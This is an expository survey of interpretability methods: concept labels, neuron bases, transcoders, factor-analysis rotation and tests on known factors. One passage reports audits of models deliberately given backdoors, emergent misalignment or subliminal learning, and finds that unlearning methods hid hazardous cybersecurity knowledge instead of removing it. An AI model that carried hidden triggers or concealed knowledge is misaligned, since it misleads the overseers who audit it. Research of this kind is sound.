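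Guide Labs distinguishes causal faithfulness, which concerns a concept's effect on the output, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether its description is right. It gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, which is known as leakage. The concept's calculated contribution would be correct even though its label was incomplete. As evidence of semantic faithfulness, the company uses the detection results, the small study with annotators, and the match between concept names and the words they promote. That match averages 3.77 out of 5 in the final model. This evidence supports most labels as rough descriptions, but an auditor who cares about one label would have to check it separately.

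Outside researchers have begun to use the labels, with mixed results. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used them to study why examples in a prompt made the model more overconfident when answering medical questions. The largest changes were in generic concepts for procedures and reasoning, not medical ones, which is a plausible but not very specific explanation of the overconfidence. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which also used Steerling-8B, concludes that mechanistic methods can't correct a language model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. It describes the concepts as coming from a medical atlas, but Guide Labs classifies only 8% of them under medicine, so the vocabulary may have been too coarse for the task.

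Every method that gives a direction a single name faces a more basic doubt, because the direction's effect may change with its strength or when another direction is added. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steers ordinary language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. He also found pairs of directions that each produce one task but together produce an unrelated one. He built these directions deliberately, and they may be rare among directions learned from labels. Steerling-8B's last step is linear by design, so doubling a concept there doubles its contribution. But Guide Labs steers the model by adding directions in earlier layers, where nothing guarantees this. A successful test at one strength therefore doesn't show that adding more of the direction strengthens the same concept.

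## The view that the network's own computation fixes the axes

Sparsity methods search for axes in the shape of the data, while people specify the axes in confirmatory models and Steerling-8B. Other researchers look at the system that produced the data. Many descriptions fit the four tests equally well because the analyst sees only one table of correlations. If the analyst can also see how a network uses its representations, or how test results change when conditions change, descriptions that fit the table equally well may lead to different predictions about this new evidence.

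### Why neurons have preferred axes

Every layer of a standard transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. It multiplies the running vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the product to the running vector. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

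The nonlinear function removes the freedom to rotate. For example, with two ReLU neurons, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The two results have different lengths, so no further rotation can make them match.

A short argument shows which changes of axes do survive. Suppose that, after a change of axes *Q*, some fixed matrix *A* could convert the old activations into the new ones, so that

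ReLU(*Qh*) = *A* ReLU(*h*)

for every *h*. When every entry of *h* is negative, the right-hand side is zero. *Qh* can then never have a positive entry, which means that *Q* contains no negative numbers. When every entry of *h* is positive, ReLU changes nothing on either side, so *A* = *Q*. Now suppose one row of *Q* had two positive entries. A vector with 1 in one of those places, −1 in the other and zeros elsewhere would give different results on the two sides. Each row of *Q* therefore has just one positive entry, and *Q* can only reorder the neurons and rescale them.

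Most recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is SiLU(*g*)·*u*, where *g* and *u* are two weighted sums of the running vector's entries and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Reversing the sign of both *u* and the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. Researchers often treat its positive and negative activations as two separate units.

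Neurons also give the running vector a set of directions, because each neuron adds its activation times one fixed column of the second matrix.

The preferred axes follow from the architecture. An untrained network with random weights has the same ones, so the algebra can't show that neurons mean something to people.

### Circuits made of neurons

In 2026 several groups tested whether neurons are a good description of trained language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour. In one of their tasks, Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". Let *m* be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The researchers kept the circuit's units as they were, set all other units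 to their average values, and measured *m* again. The circuit's faithfulness is

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(none))

where *m*(none) is the value with every unit set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of entries of the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neuron activations. The neuron activations and the output come from the same computation, but only the neurons' axes have a special role in the architecture. The comparison is imperfect because the output has fewer entries, and the most important ones were concentrated in the last two layers. Rotating the neuron activations would be a stricter control.

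Earlier research had compared SAE features with these mixed outputs, which made the network's own units look worse than they are. Arora and colleagues also switched to a different method, RelP, for estimating each unit's effect. RelP treats every nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant for a given input, so one backward pass estimates the effects of all units. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful, much like circuits of SAE features. With the older method, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits, so the match depends partly on the quality of the estimates.

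They then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and used RelP to find 257 neurons with large effects. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activations altered the model's top answer for every group except the one about states in general. Some neurons therefore have roles people can name, but the researchers chose these 23 partly because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 also had large effects.

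### Dictionaries that return to the neurons

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active directions from a large learned dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of the learned features are copies of the MLP's neurons, even though training doesn't use those neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Across 13 published transcoders, neuron features made up roughly half of the active features in late layers, but far fewer in early ones.

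The researchers also trained transcoders twice on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. Their counts imply the following rates of recurrence:

| Dictionary size | Neuron features that reappear with another seed | Other features that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

This partly explains why dictionaries change with the seed. Training reliably finds the axes that the network's computation favours, but its other results vary between runs. At the largest size, just over half of the recurring features are not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski slightly overstate the result when they write that only neuron features recur. Transcoders are also especially likely to find neurons, because the output they predict is a sum of the neurons' contributions. The result may not hold for an SAE trained on the running vector,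 which has to describe the sum of many layers' outputs.

They also compared transcoders with the MLP itself, keeping only its most active neurons at each position and then applying one trained linear correction. This reduced MLP reproduced the original MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but putting it back into the model changed the next-word predictions less than putting in a transcoder. Some of what a transcoder learns beyond the neurons therefore improves the reconstruction without much effect on the model's behaviour. Without the linear correction, the neurons did badly on both measures.

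### How much the strongest activations carry

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero at every step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

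They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a description of each. A language model given only a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The test was fairly easy because it mixed in random text. A description as vague as "places in the American West" would often be enough to separate passages about Colorado from random ones.

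Simulation is harder because it requires predicting the activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then substituted activations predicted from the neuron's description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage they estimated was repairable. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions capture something about what makes the neurons fire.

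The 92.2% figure leaves out the one expert in each layer that processes every token, which the researchers left untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai included this expert and found that Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

The same post applied this budget to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The larger models are therefore proportionally sparser but harder to read. Even with an accurate description of every neuron, an auditor of the largest model would have to summarise hundreds of thousands of activations for each token, and any summary would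 group neurons in ways that the architecture doesn't determine.

### Neurons with several roles

Interpretability researchers had moved away from neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The axis of such a neuron can be well defined and still be hard to label with a single concept.

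Nick Cammarata, who helped find that neuron's early counterparts, now thinks the problem is mostly an illusion. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation.) About another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He thinks neurons grow by adding patterns close to those they already detect. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then added "diy" and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

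Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on how weak an activation he counts and on what he regards as "one thing". One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. It could be labelled "*Titanic*" if only strong activations count, or "historic sea travel" if the threshold is lower. So although the network fixes the neuron, the neuron's label depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

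Tigges and colleagues handle this by sorting each neuron's firings into modes, according to which other neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the effect. One neuron that responded to Colorado also had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons' strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse when the sample included weaker activations.

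Some neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs make more sense when you look at their effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times, it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

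However, the 1% figure applies to single occasions, so a neuron could still have different uses on different occasions. An auditor who knows only that the "John" neuron fired can't tell whether the model was dealing with scripture or stolen passwords.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact about the world wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. For such facts, the natural unit for an audit is a group of neurons, but the computation gives no equally precise rule for where a group ends.

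The evidence from image models is mixed. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has preferred axes because its neurons are ReLUs. Yet *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's principal components were both more complete and easier to interpret than its neurons. The late layers of InceptionV1, another early image model, are hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to ordinary flaws in the architecture. After he fixed those flaws, keeping the model size and training data the same, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If he is right, whether concepts line up with neurons depends on design details, and an auditor would have to check this for each new kind of model.

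### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Neuron axes have a practical advantage when a developer finetunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). The finetuned model starts from the base model's weights, so each of its neurons has an obvious counterpart in the base model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used this correspondence to audit models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws.

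Some of these models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to much broader bad behaviour, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Comparing each neuron with its earlier version let the researchers find neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor identify that behaviour. The researchers also found that finetuning reused functions that neurons had acquired during the original training.

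They also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A behavioural test could easily miss this, since the model gives wrong answers either way.

Audits of this kind need the base model, which outsiders often don't have. They also detect what finetuning changed, so a flaw already present in the base model would not stand out.

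### Parallel proportional profiles

Psychologists can't read weights from a person's brain, but they can retest people after something has changed. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, used this possibility to answer Thurstone, who by 1947 was calling the search for unique factors "an illusory hunt for absolutes". Harshman agreed about factors that only describe data. The measurements of a set of boxes can be summarised by length, width and height, or by combinations of them, whichever is more convenient. But factors that explain the data also lead to predictions about new situations. A theory with one general ability and a theory with several correlated abilities can imply the same correlations today but different patterns of loss after brain damage or while on a drug.

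In 1944, Raymond Cattell turned this into a rule for choosing axes, which he called parallel proportional profiles. Suppose people take the same tests under two conditions, and the influence of each real factor changes by a different proportion. All the loadings on a given factor are then multiplied by the same number, so its profile across the tests keeps its shape. A rotated axis mixes two factors that have changed by different proportions, so its profile changes shape.

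The simplest case has as many tests as factors, uncorrelated factors and no unique parts. Let Λ be the table of loadings, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be diagonal tables of the factors' variances under the two conditions. The covariances between tests are

Σ₁ = Λ*D*₁Λᵀ and Σ₂ = Λ*D*₂Λᵀ

Multiply the first by the inverse of the second:

Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ = Λ*D*₁Λᵀ(Λᵀ)⁻¹*D*₂⁻¹Λ⁻¹ = Λ*D*₁*D*₂⁻¹Λ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by Λ on the right gives Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹Λ = Λ*D*₁*D*₂⁻¹. Each column of Λ is therefore an eigenvector of Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹, meaning that the matrix only rescales it, by the ratio of that factor's variances under the two conditions. If all the ratios differ, the matrix has no eigenvectors in other directions, and the data fix the columns up to order, sign and scale. If two factors have the same ratio, every combination of their columns is also an eigenvector, so those two columns can again be rotated.

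Take one verbal test and one number test from the earlier example, with their unique parts removed. Each has a variance of 0.64, and their covariance is 0.32. These figures fit a general factor and a contrast as well as they fit two near-separate abilities. Now suppose that under a second condition each variance is 1.12 and the covariance is 0.80. Then

Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ = [0.75, −0.25; −0.25, 0.75]

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), and multiplying it by (1, −1) returns (1, −1). The axes are the general factor, whose variance has doubled, and the contrast, whose variance hasn't changed. The column for near-separate verbal ability, (0.773, 0.207), becomes (0.53, −0.04), which lies on a different line. Had the variance of that verbal ability doubled instead, the second table would have had variances of 1.24 and 0.68 and a covariance of 0.48, and the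 same calculation would have returned the two near-separate abilities.

The second condition thus determines what had to be assumed under simple structure. But any two covariance tables of this kind have such a solution, even if they arose in some other way. Suppose the true factors are the oblique abilities, with a correlation of 0.5 in both conditions, and the variance of verbal ability doubles in the second. The method then gives a "verbal" factor whose loading on the number test is 22% of its loading on the verbal test, when the true figure is zero. The fit is perfect, so the analyst can't detect the error from it. With three or more conditions, the model can be tested, because a single Λ has to fit all the tables and may not.

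Harshman removed the need for uncorrelated factors by working with the scores themselves. His model, PARAFAC (short for parallel factors), writes the result of test *i* for person *j* on occasion *k* as

*x*ᵢⱼₖ = Σₗ λᵢₗ ξⱼₗ *c*ₖₗ

where *c*ₖₗ is the strength of factor *l* on that occasion. In the simple case above, the table of results from one occasion is Λ*C*₁Ξ and the table from another is Λ*C*₂Ξ, with the same people's factor scores in Ξ. Comparing the two tables directly makes Ξ cancel out, whatever the correlations between the factors. Harshman's paper includes a proof of uniqueness by Robert Jennrich, and the loadings need not have simple structure.

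The method makes the strong assumption that an occasion multiplies everyone's score on a factor by the same number. If a course in arithmetic helps some people and confuses others, the model is wrong. Harshman concluded that the method suits variation in a whole system but not independent variation in the objects within it. He applied it to the pitch and the first three resonant frequencies of 11 people's voices as they said eight vowels. One might expect a vowel to alter everyone's voice in a similar way. The solution was unique, and its three factors agreed with what phoneticians already knew about vowels.

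### Interventions, environments and footprints

Machine learning researchers face a harder version of the problem, because a network may turn the underlying factors into pixels or words through a complicated nonlinear function. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) surveys several kinds of extra information that make those factors identifiable. Some methods use information recorded with the data, such as its time or source. Others compare several views of one scene, data from environments with different distributions, or data from before and after an intervention. An intervention that changes one real factor leaves the others alone, but in a rotated description it usually changes several factors at once. These results extend Cattell's idea to changes more general than a change in variance.

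Zheng and colleagues study what remains possible without any of this information. They consider networks that learn to predict the representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. An earlier theorem shows that such a network can learn the state of the world up to a rotation if the state follows a particular normal process. Varimax and ICA can't remove this rotation, because the state is normally distributed. The rotation matters in practice because it can mix variables. If one learned variable combines the positions of a cup and a knife, a household robot that changes this variable to move the cup will also affect the knife.

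DSReg, the method in the title, uses the way observations depend on the state. Let *z* be the list of true factors and *x* the observed variables, such as pixels. The footprint of factor *i* is the set of observed variables it affects, those *x*ᵣ for which ∂*x*ᵣ/∂*z*ᵢ is not always zero. Mixing two factors gives each mixture a footprint that covers both original footprints. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest non-zero derivatives.

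The theorem guarantees that this recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, under two conditions. No two factors can have the same footprint, and the effects of different factors on one observed variable must not be fixed multiples of one another or otherwise cancel in constant proportions.

This is Thurstone's simple structure with derivatives in place of loadings. The condition on footprints is much weaker than his criteria, because it allows one footprint to lie inside another and a factor to affect every observed variable, as Spearman's general ability does. A general factor and a contrast that both affect all four tests would still fail the condition, because their footprints are identical.

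The ban on cancellation is strict enough to exclude any test in ordinary factor analysis that loads on two factors, because the derivatives there are constants and two constants are always multiples of each other. DSReg relies on nonlinearity, much as neurons do. It also needs derivatives, which text doesn't supply directly because it consists of separate words. Applying the result to the concepts in a language model would require a substitute for derivatives and a reason to think that the concepts are independent and normally distributed. The food and potato features suggest that they often aren't.

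### From a preferred axis to a name

Even if the computation or a change of conditions has settled the axes, the auditor has only a list of unnamed neurons or columns of loadings. Two names for the same axis can differ widely. In the verb circuit studied by Arora and colleagues, an automatic system described one neuron's positive activations as words for qualities or categories. After looking at the passages that activated the neuron, the researchers decided that it responds to plural nouns in several languages. Only the second description explains why the neuron matters for choosing between "has" and "have".

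The name people give a neuron also depends on which texts they look at. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this concern about Goodfire's descriptions, and notes that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's firing on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts an auditor cares about most.

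Conversely, many concepts that people can name have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the phrase itself. The figure for neurons was close to zero, though it rose to 20.1% in a recent mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons. Some neurons detect properties that few people would think to name. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found small sets of neurons that detect whether a number in a sum falls within a certain range.

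Labels that people care about can also fail to match any single preferred axis. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as detectors of harmful text by reading their descriptions and the passages that activate them. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. What people count as harmful depends on law, custom and context, and there is no particular reason to expect that training a network to predict text will produce a neuron for exactly that category. The trained classifiers do better because they can combine many axes to fit the label.

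Changing the conditions has a small advantage when naming an axis, because the change is a clue to the name. In the two-test example, the calculation returned an axis on which both tests load equally, which could stand for general ability, motivation or speed. Speed becomes a plausible name if the second condition was a stricter time limit, and motivation does if it was a cash prize for good results. An experimenter who can apply both conditions separately can find out whether they affect the same axis. No rotation of the original correlations could reveal this.

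## Whether the methods recover factors that are known in advance

All these methods rest on assumptions about factors that nobody can inspect, so a clear result on real data can't show that the assumptions were right. Psychologists and machine learning researchers have therefore also tested the methods on boxes, blocks of metal and artificial sentences, where they knew the factors beforehand.

### Thurstone's boxes

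In 1940 Thurstone invented the dimensions of 20 boxes and calculated 20 measurements for each from its length *x*, width *y* and height *z*. R Documentation's *Factor Pattern and Factor Correlations for Thurstone's 20 hypothetical box attributes*, a manual page for statistical software, lists the measurements. Nine depend on one dimension, such as *x*² or log *x*. Another nine depend on two, such as *xy* or 2*x* + 2*y*, and the volume and the internal diagonal depend on all three. Thurstone extracted three factors from the correlations. None of them matched a dimension of the boxes until he rotated them to simple structure, which made them recognisable as length, width and height.

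The factor model treats every measurement as a weighted sum of the factors, but a box's volume is the product of its length, width and height. The method still works here because many curves are nearly straight over a short range. For whole-number lengths from 1 to 5, for example, length correlates 0.98 with its square and 0.89 with its exponential.

The choice of measurements also helped, because each dimension is absent from nine of the 20, which provides the zeros that simple structure requires. Thurstone later set a harder problem. His laboratory measured 30 real boxes and calculated 26 functions of their dimensions, including ratios such as *x*/*y*. Only three of the 26, the dimensions themselves, depend on a single dimension. Thurstone rotated these factors by eye. R Documentation's *Correlation matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* gives code that applies varimax to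 his correlations, then again with a weighting that favours measurements likely to load on one factor, "to reveal the underlying factor structure". An analyst who didn't already know that structure would not have had this reason to prefer the weighted result.

The choice of measurements also determines which factors count as the right answer. A rectangle can be described by its length *x* and width *y*, or by its area and proportions, whose logarithms are log *x* + log *y* and log *x* − log *y*. A factory might set the area and proportions of its boxes separately, and those two decisions would then determine length and width. Simple structure would still favour length and width if the analyst had recorded several measurements that depend only on length and several that depend only on width.

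Other researchers repeated the exercise with bottles, balls and cups of coffee. The psychologist John Overall included a bibliography of such studies in *Note on the Scientific Status of Factors* (1964). *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* describes the box, ball and coffee studies as each providing "a single demonstration", and notes that ordinary studies have no true solution for comparison. The box problem proves that simple structure *can* find real dimensions when the measurements suit it, but it doesn't show that a factor found in mental tests is equally real. To apply the result to mental tests, one would need to know that they resemble the boxes in the relevant ways.

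### Tom Swift's blocks of metal

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, used similar objects to argue the opposite. His fictional analyst, Tom Swift, knows factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics. Swift receives 63 solid metal blocks, seven of each of nine metals, including gold, lead and aluminium. Armstrong drew the blocks' width and thickness at random from the whole numbers 1 to 4, and their length from 1 to 6, with length no less than width and width no less than thickness.

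Swift's staff take 11 measurements of each block: thickness, width, length, volume, density, weight, surface area, cross-sectional area, total edge length, internal diagonal and cost per pound. Five of these (the three dimensions, density and cost per pound) determine the other six exactly.

Swift calculates principal components and keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that each accounts for more variance than a single measurement does. He rotates them at right angles and interprets only loadings above 0.70. This gives him three factors:

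| Swift's name for the factor | Measurements that load on it, ignoring sign |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness 0.94, volume 0.93, surface area 0.86, width 0.74, weight 0.72, edge length 0.70 |
| Intensity | Density 0.96, cost per pound 0.92 |
| Shortness | Length 0.95, internal diagonal 0.88, cross-sectional area 0.74 |

The three components together explain 90.7% of the variance, but any rotation of them would explain just as much, so the figure isn't evidence for these particular axes. It also doesn't show that three is the right number of components. Armstrong thought that a science built on compactness, intensity and shortness would have progressed much more slowly than one built on the five original measurements.

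When Swift keeps four factors, they correspond roughly to thickness, width, length and a combination of density and cost. Armstrong found this solution reasonable, but only because he knew the answer. Swift then adds nine properties of the metals, such as hardness and boiling point, and gets five factors that explain almost 90% of the variance. He has difficulty naming them, but calls them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

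Armstrong concluded that analysts should write down the factors they expect before they see the results, because otherwise they have no way to evaluate them. In the working-paper version of the study, Armstrong admitted that he and other analysts had often tried different combinations until the factors "looked the way they wanted them to look". (A year later, he and Peer Soelberg tried a similar exercise with random numbers.)

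### The same blocks with other methods

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blamed six of Armstrong's choices rather than factor analysis itself. Swift used principal components, which don't separate shared variance from the part unique to each measurement. He trusted the eigenvalue rule, kept the axes at right angles and ignored loadings below an arbitrary cutoff. He also had only one measurement of cost, and several of his measurements were products of the underlying dimensions, although the model assumes weighted sums.

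Armstrong's way of generating the blocks made axes at right angles especially unsuitable. A block can't be thicker than it is wide, so thickness and width tend to rise together. Preacher and MacCallum simulated 10,000 blocks by the same rules and found correlations of 0.60 between thickness and width, 0.37 between width and length, and 0.22 between thickness and length. They note that Thurstone had allowed correlated axes in his box problem for much the same reason.

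The original data were no longer available, so they used a table of correlations that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker had reconstructed in 1970. They first reproduced Swift's results, then fitted a proper factor model. To choose the number of factors, they looked for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues after removing unique variance. The fourth was 0.52 and the fifth 0.09. They also compared the eigenvalues with those expected from random data, and both methods pointed to four factors. With oblique axes, the loadings on these factors included the following:

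| Measurement | Thickness factor | Width factor | Length factor | Density and cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 1.06 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Width | 0.03 | 1.02 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Length | −0.05 | −0.08 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Density | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Cost per pound | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.75 |
| Volume | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

Loadings can exceed 1 when axes are oblique. The three dimensions are much clearer than they were with four components at right angles, where the width measurement loaded 0.89 on width but also 0.38 on thickness and 0.24 on length.

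The reply shows that Armstrong's three-factor result was avoidable, and it gives an analyst like Swift a reason to choose four factors without knowing any geometry. But the improved analysis doesn't recover all five of Armstrong's factors. Density and cost per pound share a factor, and their loadings imply a correlation of about 0.75 between them. With only one measure of cost, a separate cost factor couldn't be distinguished from whatever is unique to that measure. The loadings for volume are also misleading, because volume depends equally on all three dimensions but loads mainly on thickness, probably because thickness varies most relative to its average.

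Armstrong's more general point, that being able to interpret a factor is weak evidence that it is real, also holds. His own four-factor solution had already produced almost the same names, and Preacher and MacCallum accept that choosing the number of factors involves judging which solution is easiest to interpret. Swift could interpret his factors too, and named two of them compactness and impressiveness.

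In their second example, they reanalysed scores from 24 mental tests taken by 145 schoolchildren in Illinois. The procedure Swift used gave five components, while theirs gave four factors, for verbal ability, numerical speed, spatial ability and memory. They preferred the four because the small loadings were closer to zero, a criterion of simple structure, and because the factors resembled those that earlier analysts had found. They had no other way to check the result, because the true factors, unlike the dimensions of the blocks, were unknown.

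### Sentences with known labels

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran a similar test on language models. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences from four chosen concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

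The researchers fed these sentences to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained probes and several types of SAE on the models' representations. They knew the concepts behind every sentence, but this is weaker knowledge than Thurstone had, because his measurements were exact functions of length, width and height. Nobody knows whether Pythia, which was trained on other text, has a single unit for tense. If an SAE doesn't find one, it may have missed the unit, or the model may not have one.

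The information itself was certainly there. Probes on the middle layer identified each concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on unrelated concepts. To find out whether single features could do as well, Mueller and colleagues used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept, they chose the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with the label in the training sentences. They then calculated that feature's correlation with the label in the test sentences and averaged over concepts:

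MCC = (1/*n*) Σⱼ corr(*f*₍ⱼ₎, *z*ⱼ)

where *z*ⱼ is the label for concept *j*, *f*₍ⱼ₎ is the feature chosen for it and *n* is the number of concepts. They treated each value, such as "science", as its own yes-or-no label. A score of 1 means that every concept has its own feature, up to order and scale.

Probes did much better than SAEs on this measure. The best SAEs were TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between the representations of two sentences. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the artificial sentences.

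Mueller and colleagues also correlated two of the concepts in the training data by adding more positive sentences about science. The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then declined, but stayed above the SAEs' until about 0.9. The sparse shift autoencoders were unaffected, as their theory predicts. Correlating past tense with passive voice instead gave much the same results.

### One concept, many features

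A low MCC can have several causes, one of which is that an SAE splits a concept across several features. Suppose half of all sentences are in the past tense, and an SAE has ten features that each respond to a different tenth of the past-tense sentences. Together, the ten features identify past tense perfectly, but each has a correlation of only 0.23 with the label.

To separate such cases, Mueller and colleagues used a set of measures called DCI-ES. They trained classifiers to predict every concept from the features and recorded how much each feature contributed. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of feature *i*'s total importance that goes to concept *j*, and *q*ᵢⱼ the share of concept *j*'s total importance that comes from feature *i*. With *d* concepts and *m* features, disentanglement and completeness are

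*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log *p*ᵢⱼ / log *d*

*C*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *q*ᵢⱼ log *q*ᵢⱼ / log *m*

*D*ᵢ is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all concepts. Completeness, *C*ⱼ, is 1 if only one feature helps to predict a concept and 0 if all features help equally. For a concept spread evenly over 10 out of 100 features, completeness is 0.5, even if those features respond to nothing else.

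All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most features were sensitive to one concept, but low on completeness, because each concept was divided among many features. A probe generally needed about ten features before its performance levelled off, and for the ordinary ReLU SAEs even 50 weren't enough. That is a lot for a concept as simple as the tense of a generated sentence. An auditor who watches only the best "past tense" feature would miss many past-tense sentences.

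### Reading a concept and changing it

Mueller and colleagues used steering to test whether activating a feature changes only the concept it is sensitive to, as one might expect if most features are sensitive to just one. They took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and let the model continue its computation. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept had changed.

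They define a feature's selectivity as the size of the change in its own concept divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The table gives the average selectivity for each type of SAE, with the value for the best single feature in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation between science and positive sentiment in training | Selectivity in Pythia-70M | Selectivity in Gemma-2-2B |
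|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept but also changed others. Selectivity divides the change in the intended value by the summed changes in about eight others, so a score of 0.29 means that an unrelated value typically changes by roughly two-fifths as much as the intended one, and 0.84 means about a seventh as much. The first would be a serious problem for an auditor who wants to change one concept at a time, while the second might be tolerable. Correlated training data can't explain the side effects, since they were also large when the correlation was only 0.1.

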